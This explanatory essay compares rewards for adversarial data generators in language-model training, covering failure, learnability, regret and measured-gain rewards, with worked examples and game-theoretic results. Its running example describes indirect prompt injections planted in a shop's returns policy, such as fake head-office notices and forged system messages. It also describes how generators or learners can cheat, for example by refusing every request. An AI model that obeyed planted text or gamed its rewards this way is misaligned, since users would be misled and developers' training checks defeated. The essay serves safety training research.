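# Should Adversarial Data Generators Be Rewarded for Model Failures or for Learning Progress?

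## How adversarial data generation works and what the generator can be paid for

Adversarial data generation trains a machine-learning model on examples that a second model writes to expose the first one's weaknesses. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and safe behaviour. In safety work it is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone hostile does. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train one language model to red-team another since 2022, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026).

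In adversarial data generation, a generator writes examples, a learner responds to them, and a judge (a program, a classifier or a person) decides whether each response is acceptable. Papers also call the generator an attacker, a teacher or a proposer, and the learner a defender, a student or a solver. The generator also learns, from a reward, which is a number attached to each example it writes. The developer must choose what the reward measures, and can make it rise when the learner fails or when training on the example improves the learner. These measures differ because a model can fail at something many times without learning from it.

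### One round of the loop

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent built on a language model. A customer asks whether she can return a pair of boots after five weeks, and the agent opens the shop's returns policy to find out. Someone has planted a sentence in the policy telling any AI that reads it to announce that the customer has won a car. A good agent answers the question about the boots and ignores the planted sentence. This kind of attack is called an indirect prompt injection, because the hostile instruction comes from third-party content the agent reads rather than from the user. The instruction about the car comes from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which used harmless goals like this one to train an attacker at OpenAI.

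One round of training runs as follows.

1. A program picks a customer's question, a document and the spot in the document where hostile text may go. The generator receives these along with a goal, here the announcement about the car.
2. The generator writes the text to plant, say a fake notice from head office about a prize draw.
3. The learner answers the customer several times over, perhaps eight. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the answers differ.
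4. The judge scores each answer. For prompt injections, Beutel and colleagues give this job to another language model, which answers a yes-or-no question built from the goal, such as whether the text mentions winning a car.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters so that answers like the accepted ones become more likely.
6. The same kind of algorithm adjusts the generator so that texts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely, and the next round begins with both models changed.

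Real systems need safeguards against cheating by both the generator and the learner. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe such a loop at OpenAI, in which every attack is checked before it reaches the learner and earns zero if it breaks the rules. For example, a generator could get the car mentioned by rewriting the customer's question as a request for a joke about winning a car, but a real attacker couldn't change the question. The learner is rewarded for finishing the original task as well as for resisting the attack, because otherwise it could score perfectly by refusing to open any document. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, block the same shortcut by having the attacker make innocent requests look suspicious and penalizing the learner when it refuses them.

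Methods differ in when they update the generator and the learner. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker and defenders at the same time, and Liu and colleagues have a single model play both parts. *AR²* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) alternates between 40 updates for a generator that rewrites programming problems as elaborate stories and 100 updates for the learner that has to solve them. All three are forms of co-training, in which each side adapts to the other. Developers can also train a generator against a frozen learner, in which case only the generator adapts.

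### Four things to pay for

Most of the rewards are based on the learner's success rate, p, which is the share of its sampled answers to one example that the judge accepts. If six of the eight answers to the boots question stay on the subject and two announce a car, p is 0.75. Safety papers usually report the attack success rate instead, which for a single prompt is 1 − p. Some papers define it differently. Wallace and colleagues, for example, at one point use the term for the share of test cases in which at least one of many attempts succeeds, which can be far higher.

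The four rewards are these:

- The failure reward is the share of the learner's answers that the judge rejects: 1 − p.
- The learnability reward is highest when the learner succeeds half the time and falls to zero at either end: p(1 − p).
- Regret is the gap between the best score that anyone could achieve on the example and the score the learner gets: U(best) − U(learner).
- The measured-gain reward is the learner's improvement on a fixed or sampled set of reference problems after it trains on the generated examples: accuracy after − accuracy before.

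Five invented cases from the shop show where the first three differ. In these cases, the judge accepts an answer only if it deals with the customer's question and does not mention winning a car.

| Planted text | p | Failure | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt order in capitals, which the agent always ignores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fake head-office notice, which works two times in eight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
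| A fake entry in the customer's record, which works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A forged system message, which works every time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A line about the car, when the customer has asked what the document's last line is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, no answer can pass, because an honest reply has to mention the car and a reply that leaves it out doesn't answer the question. The failure reward is still at its maximum, but regret is zero because nobody could have done better.

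Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, interpret p(1 − p) as a rough measure of expected improvement, where p is the chance that the learner happens to succeed in a way it can learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prefer this interpretation, under which examples whose outcomes hardly vary are too easy or too hard.

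Regret is hard to compute in practice because the best achievable score is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates that score with the score of a second agent trained in the same simulated world. This is hardly a problem for most safety examples, because the agent can nearly always ignore the planted text or decline the request. The best score is then 1, and regret equals the failure reward, as in the first four rows. That leaves failure, learnability and measured gain as the distinct options for safety training, unless the examples themselves are faulty.

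Measured gain has no column because p does not determine it. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) computes it directly. The generator writes a batch of 64 mathematics problems, a copy of the learner trains on the batch for ten steps, and the copy is then tested on hard reference questions. The generator's reward is the copy's accuracy minus the learner's accuracy before training, and every problem in the batch gets the same reward. For the shop, the reference set might be a few hundred documents, some with planted text and some clean. A batch of fake notices that raised the agent's accuracy on this set from 71% to 73% would get a reward of 0.02.

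All this extra training takes a lot of computing, but the gain can be estimated with less. Training on an example would shift the learner's parameters in some direction, and so would training on the reference problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the generator for the similarity of the two directions, called gradient alignment, without carrying out either shift. It argues against relying on p alone because two tasks with the same success rate can exercise quite different skills. For example, a fake notice and a fake customer record might each fool the agent half the time, but practice on one might help the agent resist real attacks much more than practice on the other. Measured gain and gradient alignment both reward learning progress, the change in the learner's competence over a stretch of training.

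### Why identical scores teach nothing

Much of this training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, in the plain account of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Each answer gets an advantage, a number that sets how hard training pushes on that answer and in which direction:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

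In the head-office notice example, each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected one scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The six good answers each get +0.58 and the two that announced a car each get −1.73, so training moves the learner slightly towards the good answers and strongly away from the other two.

All eight answers to the forged system message score 0, so each equals the average and the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, so the scores produce no update. Eight perfect answers have the same effect. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, discards both kinds of prompt and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts whose answers receive different scores.

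A group-relative learner may need many answers to get a mixed group, which has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability of success. That is three answers at p = 0.5, about ten at 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99. The denominator, p(1 − p), is the learnability reward, so the learner needs fewer answers to get a signal from examples with high learnability, though this doesn't mean the signal is useful.

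This is a problem for the failure reward because 1 − p is largest at p = 0, where such a learner gets no update. One common fix, which *CompassPlay* describes in earlier work, is to reward the generator with 1 − p only when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

But the missing update is partly an artefact of the training method. If the judge gives graded scores, eight bad answers can still receive different scores. A developer can also supply the right answer. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trains the learner by direct preference optimisation, which takes two answers to a prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. Each successful attack that enters training provides such a pair, with a short refusal preferred over the harmful answer, so an attack that works every time is still usable. Supplying the right answer is easier in safety than in mathematics.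 Anyone can write the correct response to a planted sentence about a car, but if the learner never finds a proof, there may be nobody who has one to supply.

The generator can stall in the same way. In Tava's set-up, it writes 16 attacks for each goal and GRPO compares them. If all 16 fail, the generator learns nothing from that goal. A learner that gets too far ahead therefore deprives the generator of training signal, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives the generator some preliminary training to prevent this.

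### Auditing a model and improving it

An adversarial generator can produce examples for training a model or for evaluating it, and papers often mention both uses together, as Beutel and colleagues do. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents its attacker both as a training opponent that makes the model safer and as a reusable tool for finding failures before release. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both purposes.

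An audit is meant to show how a model fails. The goals listed in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) include finding the limits of a model's capabilities, producing edge cases and discovering risks before they appear in deployment. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of public red-teaming exercises as a complete view of the system's "harm surface". A failure that recurs on every attempt is an excellent finding for an auditor, even if no training method could use it, but a second copy of it adds almost nothing. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) accordingly measures attack success separately for each goal, so that the results reflect the range of failures found as well as their number. Rewarding the generator for failures comes close to meeting the auditor's needs, provided something stops it from submitting the same failure twice.

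Training aims to produce a better model, and the best examples for that purpose need not be failures. Sundaram and colleagues describe a model that cannot solve a difficult calculus question but could write itself easy exercises on the chain rule. Those exercises may be what the model needs, but they would be useless in an audit report. Conversely, a shop with a million customers would want to know about a planted sentence that fools its agent once in a thousand conversations, but such a rare failure is of little use in training. With eight attempts, the learner has less than a 1% chance of producing a mixed group, and the failure and learnability rewards are both about 0.001.

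### Narrowing, unlearnable examples and gaps in coverage

Whatever it is rewarded for, a generator can end up giving the learner poor material. One way this happens is narrowing, where the generator concentrates on a few kinds of example that bring in reward. Beutel and colleagues describe earlier attackers that overfitted to their reward and repeatedly produced nearly identical successful attacks. Reinforcement learning makes whatever has worked more likely, and if the generator is rewarded only for failures, the hundredth fake notice from head office brings as much reward as the first, as long as the agent keeps falling for it. Co-training ought to help, because an agent that has trained on a hundred such notices should stop believing them, but the generator may need only a small variation to start getting rewarded again. As Tava points out, a learner that meets one trick in many versions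 has a narrower range of failures to learn from.

Other examples are unlearnable, so further training on them brings no improvement. The standard case is a simulated maze, where, as Dennis and colleagues explain, a generator rewarded more the worse the agent does has an incentive to wall off the goal. The agent then fails every time, however much it practices. In language, contradictory tasks, like the one in the table's last row, cause the same problem, as do judges that mark good answers as bad. Yeh and colleagues give their failure reward only after another model has confirmed that the rewritten problem is equivalent to the original, which has a known solution.

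Regret doesn't fully protect against this either. Monette and colleagues note that the learner sometimes lacks information that the ideal player has. If the ideal player scores 1 and the learner can't score above 0.7, regret never falls below 0.3. Suppose the shop really did raffle a car last spring, and some documents contain the genuine notice while others contain an identical planted copy. Someone who knew who wrote each notice would always answer correctly, but an agent that sees only the text has to guess, however long it trains.

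The remaining risk is a gap in coverage, where the examples never reach some relevant kinds of failure. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on a grid of 12 categories of harm by 10 styles of attack, 120 cells in all. If the attacker concentrates on a few cells, the defender trains on a biased sample of the threats. The paper measures the spread by normalised entropy, which is 1 when attacks fall evenly over all the cells and 0 when they all fall in one. An attacker that divided its attacks equally among four cells would score 0.29.

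Narrowing produces gaps, but gaps also occur without it. A generator that can edit only the returns policy will never test the agent on a hostile email, however inventive it is. Varied wording can also hide gaps. Yu and colleagues criticise diversity rewards based on text similarity because an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing one strategy. A grid of strategies is harder to satisfy by rephrasing, but it can reveal only gaps in the strategies its designers thought to include.

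## What theory says each reward selects

A generator that trains for long enough ends up writing whatever earns the most reward. We can therefore derive which examples each reward would select if the generator maximised it perfectly, and sometimes what kind of learner would result. The failure reward and regret come with guarantees about the learner's worst case, while the arguments for learnability and measured gain concern how fast the learner improves.

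### The failure reward as a zero-sum game

When the generator gains exactly what the learner loses, the two are playing a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues base Self-RedTeam, their system in which one model plays both attacker and defender, on such a game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the exchange a score, r. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

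min over attackers, max over defenders: average of r(prompt, response)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at any equilibrium of this game the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
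2. An attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker, so the average score at equilibrium must also be −1.
4. But the defender could switch to refusing everything, which is always safe and so scores at least 0.
5. The defender would gain by switching, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

Step 4 requires a plain refusal to count as safe, and Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores exactly 0, as a safe but unhelpful answer. "Safe" here means rated safe by the reward model, so the theorem does not rule out harmful responses that the reward model wrongly rates as safe.

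The proof also treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, whereas language models sample their responses. With sampling, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gave a good answer worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time and an unsafe answer otherwise would average 0 on that prompt, so the proof would not rule it out.

The game used to train Self-RedTeam differs slightly from the one in the proof, because it adds rewards for following a reasoning format and, for the attacker, for keeping the intent of the request it started from. Liu and colleagues interpret these as restrictions on the permitted strategies, enforced through penalties during training. Only infinitely heavy penalties would recover the restricted game exactly, but sufficiently heavy ones keep the error bounded. One restriction is that the defender must not refuse benign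 requests. This excludes the defender in step 4, which refuses everything, so the proof needs a stronger assumption, which may well be true, that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt while still answering the benign ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues explain why similar guarantees for simulated worlds don't carry over to neural networks. The classical results apply when one player's problem is shaped like a bowl and the other's like a dome, so that small improvements lead to the best strategy. With neural networks, both players' problems have many dips and peaks. Nobody has shown that gradient training settles at an equilibrium under these conditions, and it is unlikely to.

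Monette and colleagues offer a method that provably converges, but it has major limitations. The adversary doesn't write new levels and only adjusts how often the learner meets each level on a finite list. It also receives a bonus for spreading its choices out. The solution the method converges to is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since that solution only rules out improvement by small steps.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes practical problems with training generators by reinforcement learning. The learner keeps changing while the generator trains, and a generator of mazes has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. The generator often ends up producing a narrow set of designs. This matters for the guarantee because step 2 relies on an attacker that is free to switch to any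 prompt that works, and an attacker that uses only a few tricks no longer puts that pressure on the defender.

Even a generator that maximised the failure reward perfectly could select the wrong examples. The learner's success rate p on an impossible example stays at 0 throughout training, so the reward stays at its maximum, while the reward for other failures falls as the learner improves. Impossible examples therefore start out tied for the highest reward and can be the only ones still receiving it by the end.

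Unsolvable tasks also make the game useless for telling good learners from bad ones. If one maze has its goal walled off, every learner's worst score is 0, so a learner that solves all the other mazes does no better in the worst case than one that stands still. Self-RedTeam's theorem avoids this problem because its assumption about refusals gives every prompt at least one acceptable answer. A judge that wrongly rejected some refusals would bring the problem back.

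### Regret and how it gets stuck

A generator rewarded for regret gets nothing for the walled-off maze, because no strategy could do better there than the learner's. At an equilibrium between a generator that maximises regret and a learner that minimises it, the learner has a minimax-regret strategy, which makes its largest regret across all examples as small as possible.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more concrete result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1, failures score between 0 and 0.1, and some strategy succeeds on every solvable task. That strategy's regret is never more than 0.2, while any strategy that fails on a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.7 on that task. A minimax-regret learner must therefore succeed on every solvable task. The theorem requires that such a strategy exist and that the spread of scores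 within each class be smaller than the gap between the classes.

No such strategy exists when two tasks look identical but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze whose goal is on the left in one version and on the right in the other. The learner can't see which version it is in. Reaching the goal scores 1 and missing it scores −1, so guessing averages 0, and the regret is 1 however long the learner trains. The generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0. Regret there is at most 0.9, so the generator proposes only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The learner may therefore never learn to solve ordinary mazes, even though it could if it trained on them.

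Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The guarantee still holds, since regret never exceeds 1, but a learner that fails every ordinary maze also satisfies it. Training in the shop example from the previous section could stagnate in the same way. If a genuine raffle notice and a planted copy are identical, the agent can't get its regret below 0.5 on both, so the generator would stop proposing attacks that succeed less than half the time.

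Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve the game in rounds. Each round trains the learner until it has done what it can on the examples with the highest regret, then freezes the learner's behaviour in the situations that arise there. The generator then has to choose from the remaining examples, and the process repeats. Each round keeps the earlier guarantee, and the worst regret among the remaining examples falls or stays the same. Continuing until the generator has covered every example is infeasible in practice.

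Part of the trouble is that regret compares the learner with a player who knows which maze it is in. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) uses a fairer comparison for ordinary supervised learning. It scores each training point by the learner's loss (how badly it predicts the label) minus the loss of a second model trained on held-out data. A wrong or ambiguous label gives both models a high loss, so the difference is small. The second model predicts from the same inputs as the learner, so the score doesn't penalize the learner for lacking hidden information. The developer has to train this second model, but it can be smaller and less accurate than the learner.

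Regret measures how far the learner's score falls below the best score. It can be large even when the learner can't reduce it yet, and learnability is meant to exclude those cases.

### Learnability as the variance of a pass-or-fail result

Let X be the score of one answer, 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Its average is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, X² always equals X, so the average of X² is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

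variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect this variance to learning. A small training step raises the learner's expected score by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which points in the direction in parameter space that raises the score fastest. They show that this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor for how strongly the model's word choices respond to its parameters. If the learner always fails or always solves a question, p(1 − p) is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the learner gains nothing from that question.

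The proof assumes that the score arrives only at the end of an answer and that certain products of gradients and advantages are uncorrelated. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation removes p(1 − p) from the bound. Groups with identical scores still provide no learning signal, but among the rest the bound no longer gives a reason to favour p = 0.5.

The bound is only an upper limit on improvement, so a question with high learnability may still teach nothing. Foster and colleagues write in the conference proceedings abstract that their theory proves the method maximises expected improvement, but an upper bound cannot establish that.

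They also tried the idea on school and competition mathematics. At each training step they usually drew four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and kept those with the highest p(1 − p). Across three training algorithms, this raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and matched the ordinary method's best accuracy in one-third to two-thirds as many steps. Each step took longer, though. With one algorithm it took 280 seconds instead of 220. All the questions came from existing datasets with answer keys, so the experiments are weak evidence about a generator that can write faulty questions.

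Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive an exact formula for improvement in a much simpler setting. The learner chooses between two actions. One succeeds with probability p* and the other never does. If the learner picks the good action with probability q, its success rate p is q × p*. A basic reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the learner only after a success, which happens a fraction p of the time, and the size of the change is proportional to 1 − q, the learner's remaining doubt. The expected improvement, measured as movement towards the best parameters, is:

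2 × learning rate × p × (1 − p/p*)

If p* is 1, the improvement is proportional to p(1 − p), the usual learnability reward, which therefore assumes that every task can be solved perfectly. If the learner has already reached the ceiling (p = p*), the improvement is 0 even when p is far below 1. Tzannetos and colleagues therefore select tasks by p(p* − p), the success rate multiplied by regret. For questions a generator has invented, nobody may know p*, and a judge that accepts each answer with probability 0.5 would produce the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

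The derivation also assumes that practice on one task does not affect performance on other tasks. Learnability therefore does not measure improvement on other tasks, which is the main reason for setting exercises.

### Measured gain as a two-level problem

Measured gain counts improvement on the reference set, wherever it comes from. Sundaram and colleagues write it as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

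- Outer problem: choose the generator that maximises the average of Accuracy(θ′) on the reference set.
- Inner problem: θ′ is the learner's parameters after it trains, starting from θ, on the examples the generator wrote.

Solving the outer problem directly requires working out how each example altered each training step and how those changes affected the final accuracy. This quickly becomes intractable as the number of steps grows. Sundaram and colleagues avoid the calculation by training the generator with the change in accuracy as an ordinary reward.

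The cheaper estimate, gradient alignment, comes from considering a single small step. Let L be the learner's loss on the reference set, so that lower is better. Let g be the gradient of its loss on one generated example, and g_ref the gradient of L. Gradients point uphill, so a training step of size η on the example moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. *CompassPlay* defines the example's usefulness, U, as the resulting drop in reference loss:

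U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

Over a short distance, the change in a function is approximately its slope times the distance moved:

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · g_ref)

Substituting this into the definition gives:

U ≈ η(g · g_ref)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the results. The error shrinks with the square of η, so it is small for a small step but can build up over many steps. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) had used the same approximation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples.

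Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) scores 3, its inner product with the reference gradient, so training on it should help. An example with gradient (−1, 2) scores 0 and should make no difference, while one with gradient (−2, 0) scores −4 and should do harm. Doubling the first example's gradient to (2, 2) would double its score without improving its direction. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.95 for both (1, 1) and (2, 2).

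The derivation concerns loss, but the goal of reinforcement learning is accuracy. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail scores, the average GRPO gradient on a question points in the same direction as the gradient of its success rate. Alignment therefore predicts gains in accuracy too, though the result can fail when the judge gives graded scores. The result also explains how gradients can reveal random labels. If the judge's verdict is unrelated to the answer, the pushes towards some answers and away from others cancel out on average, so the example's gradient has no consistent direction.

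### Five families of problem under each reward

Suppose a generator can write five families of mathematics problems, and a developer measures the learner's success rate on each family before and after a short training run on it.

- Mastered problems stay at 0.99.
- Half-learned problems rise from 0.5 to 0.7.
- Problems that are too hard for now stay at 0.
- Mislabelled problems have a garbled answer key, so the judge rejects every answer and p stays at 0.
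- Problems with random labels have a judge that accepts half of all answers by chance, so p stays at 0.5.

The table gives each family's reward before training, except for progress, which is the change in p. It also includes the failure reward restricted to mixed results and Tzannetos and colleagues' product of success rate and regret.

| Family | p before → after | Failure | Failure, if 0 < p < 1 | Learnability | Regret | p × regret | Progress |
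|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Too hard for now | 0 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 0 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure reward favours the too-hard and mislabelled problems, neither of which teaches the learner anything. Restricting it to problems the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails removes both, but the half-learned problems then tie with the randomly labelled ones, as they do under learnability. Regret eliminates the mislabelled and randomly labelled problems but ranks the too-hard problems first. Progress is the only reward that selects just the half-learned problems. Multiplying success rate by regret gives nearly the same ranking, but the developer needs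 to know the best achievable score to compute it.

Yang and colleagues tested random labels on a real model by training an open model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and replacing the judge's verdict with a coin flip for half of them. When they selected problems with success rates closest to 50%, coin-flip problems made up 82% of the selection at the start and 87% after 100 steps. Selecting by gradient alignment with a small set of trusted problems reduced those shares to 18% and 30%. Average test accuracy was 44% with gradient alignment, 37% with random selection and 15% with the 50% rule. Randomizing half the verdicts is an extreme case, but the result shows that selecting for learnability can do worse than random selection when the judge is unreliable.

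Rewarding progress also has a weakness, because the generator abandons problems that are too hard for the learner. In the table these look the same as mislabelled problems, with p at 0 before and after, so no reward based only on the learner's results can distinguish the two. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make a similar point using information theory. They divide data into structure that a learner of a given size and computing budget can extract, and a remainder that looks random to it. Data that is too hard is mostly remainder, though a more capable learner might find structure in it. They conclude that adjusting rewards alone can't sustain improvement, and that the learner also needs growing capacity and information from outside.

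Problems that are too hard for the learner to practice on can still go in the reference set. Sundaram and colleagues use problems that their learner failed 128 times out of 128, and they reward a batch of easy exercises as soon as it helps the learner solve a few of them. In safety training, the developer can often supply the right response instead. If training on supplied refusals took a family of attacks from p = 0 to p = 0.9, its progress would be 0.9, and it would rank first under both the progress and failure rewards.

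### How many trials it takes to see a gain

The table treats success rates as known, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of trials. For the half-learned problems, suppose each measurement uses 64 independent trials. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gain, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/64 + 0.7 × 0.3/64) ≈ 0.085

A gain of 0.2 is a little over two standard errors, so it would usually be visible. Most batches of examples will help much less. A gain of 0.02 equals two standard errors only if the standard error is 0.01, which near p = 0.5 takes about 5,000 trials before training and another 5,000 after it.

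Chance errors in measuring learning progress can also lead to rewards for the wrong examples. Suppose a generator writes a hundred batches with random labels, and none of them improves the learner. With 64 trials per measurement, the luckiest batch would appear to produce a gain of about 0.22, more than the true gain from the half-learned problems. Repeated measurements would expose the mistake, but each one requires another round of training and testing. The failure reward is much easier to measure, since eight answers are enough to tell p = 0 from p = 0.5 more than 99% of the time.

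Sundaram and colleagues reduce the noise by testing the learner on the same 64 questions before and after training and averaging over several copies trained on the same batch. Their reference problems also have success rates near zero, where results vary less. Even so, one extra correct answer out of 64 is a gain of 0.016, more than the 0.01 average gain at which they replace the learner with its improved copy. When *CompassPlay* re-implemented the method, the rewards for 256 candidate problems took only two to four different values, which gives a generator little to learn from.

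Scoring with gradients may require fewer reference problems, because each problem supplies a gradient direction as well as a pass or fail. Yang and colleagues selected training data for the arithmetic puzzle Countdown using reference sets of different sizes. Test accuracy was 33% with ten reference problems and 34% with a hundred, against 10% for random selection. But Countdown is a narrow task, and ten problems are unlikely to represent everything that could go wrong with a customer-service agent. Scoring the candidates also added about 65% to the computation required for training in their standard set-up.

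### Rare failures and missing reference problems

The case for the failure reward rests on rare, serious failures. Suppose one customer message in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the shop's agent reveal another customer's address. For a message with that phrase, p is 0, so the failure reward is 1 and learnability is 0. Fixing the problem would raise accuracy on a reference set of ordinary messages by only 0.0001, and detecting that gain at two standard errors would take about 40,000 trials before training. But an attacker who discovered the phrase would use it every time. This is the attacker in step 2 of the Self-RedTeam proof, and neither learnability nor measured gain has a comparable guarantee against it.

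The failure reward has less of an advantage over learnability when the failure is rare among answers to a single prompt. Both rewards are then tiny and almost equal, as with the planted sentence that fools the agent once in a thousand conversations. Yet if the agent reveals the address in one answer out of 10,000, a thief who sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. The failure reward becomes noticeably larger than learnability only once the generator has found wordings that make the failure common.

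None of these rewards accounts for how much harm a failure does, so by default, revealing an address counts the same as announcing a prize car. A developer can multiply the failure reward by a measure of severity or give serious failures more weight in the reference set, but the second option works only for failures in the set.

A reference set strongly influences what the generator is rewarded for writing. In the Countdown experiment, the reference set contained only Countdown puzzles. These made up 12% of the available problems but 93% of gradient alignment's first selection. This is ideal if Countdown is the goal, but Yang and colleagues warn that a reference set that doesn't match the real task would steer selection towards the wrong problems. If the shop's reference set contained planted text in policies but no hostile emails, the generator would earn a reward for a batch of hostile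 emails only if practice on them also helped with the policies.

The reference set can also reveal problems that a failure reward would miss. If it includes harmless requests, a batch that makes the agent refuse too many of them will lower accuracy and reduce the generator's reward. But someone has to think of each kind of case and collect examples of it. A failure reward can reinforce an attack that nobody had thought of, provided the judge detects the failure.

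## Experiments on learning progress in robots and people

In the worked example with five problem families, only the learning-progress reward selected just the half-learned families, but the example supplied the success rates. A robot has to estimate its progress from its own attempts, and researchers have studied how it can do this since the early 1990s. In most of their experiments, a single machine contains both the generator and the learner. One part picks what to try next, and another part trains on the result.

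### From prediction errors to improvement

Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes a controller that acts in an environment and a "world model" that learns to predict what will happen next. Engineers often trained such models on random actions, which wastes time on things the model already predicts well or will never predict any better.

Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded the controller whenever the world model's prediction was wrong, which amounts to a failure reward. This works in an orderly environment because the model's errors shrink as it learns, so the reward shrinks too and the controller moves on to something else.

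Rewarding a controller for its model's prediction errors becomes a problem when part of the environment is random. The usual example is a television showing static. The model can't learn to predict the next pattern of dots, so its error stays high and the controller keeps getting rewarded for watching.

Suppose one light comes on at random half the time and another alternates between on and off. The best forecast for the random light is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. The error on the alternating light also starts at 0.25 but falls to 0 once the model has learned the pattern. A controller rewarded for error ends up choosing the random light. If the reward is instead the fall in error, the alternating light yields 0.25 in total and the random light yields nothing. The failure and learnability rewards in the worked example likewise steer a generator toward random-label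 problems.

Schmidhuber's solution adds a module that estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. The controller's reward is the change in this estimate after each new experience. In front of the static, the estimate settles at "unreliable", so the reward falls to zero. Schmidhuber (2010) later illustrated the idea with a room of red and blue boxes, in which every blue box contains white noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

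The 1991 test used a simulated world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. With the reward for learning progress, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber did not run the older error reward in the same test, so his case against it is supported by reasoning rather than by this experiment. He ends the paper by proposing the principle for selecting training examples "for any kind of learning system", and developers of language models now use it that way.

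### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

A robot that can do several things needs a more careful definition of progress. Suppose it stops trying to grip a ball, where its prediction error is 0.8, and starts staring at a wall, where its error is 0.1. Its error has fallen by 0.7 although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot rewarded for this fall would keep switching between activities. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within the same kind of situation, and it works out the kinds for itself:

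1. The robot stores each experience: what its sensors reported, what it did, and what its sensors reported next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region contains more than a set number of them, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's experiences, and its own list of past errors.
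4. The program averages the region's latest errors, typically about 25 of them, and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier. The fall in error is the region's learning progress.
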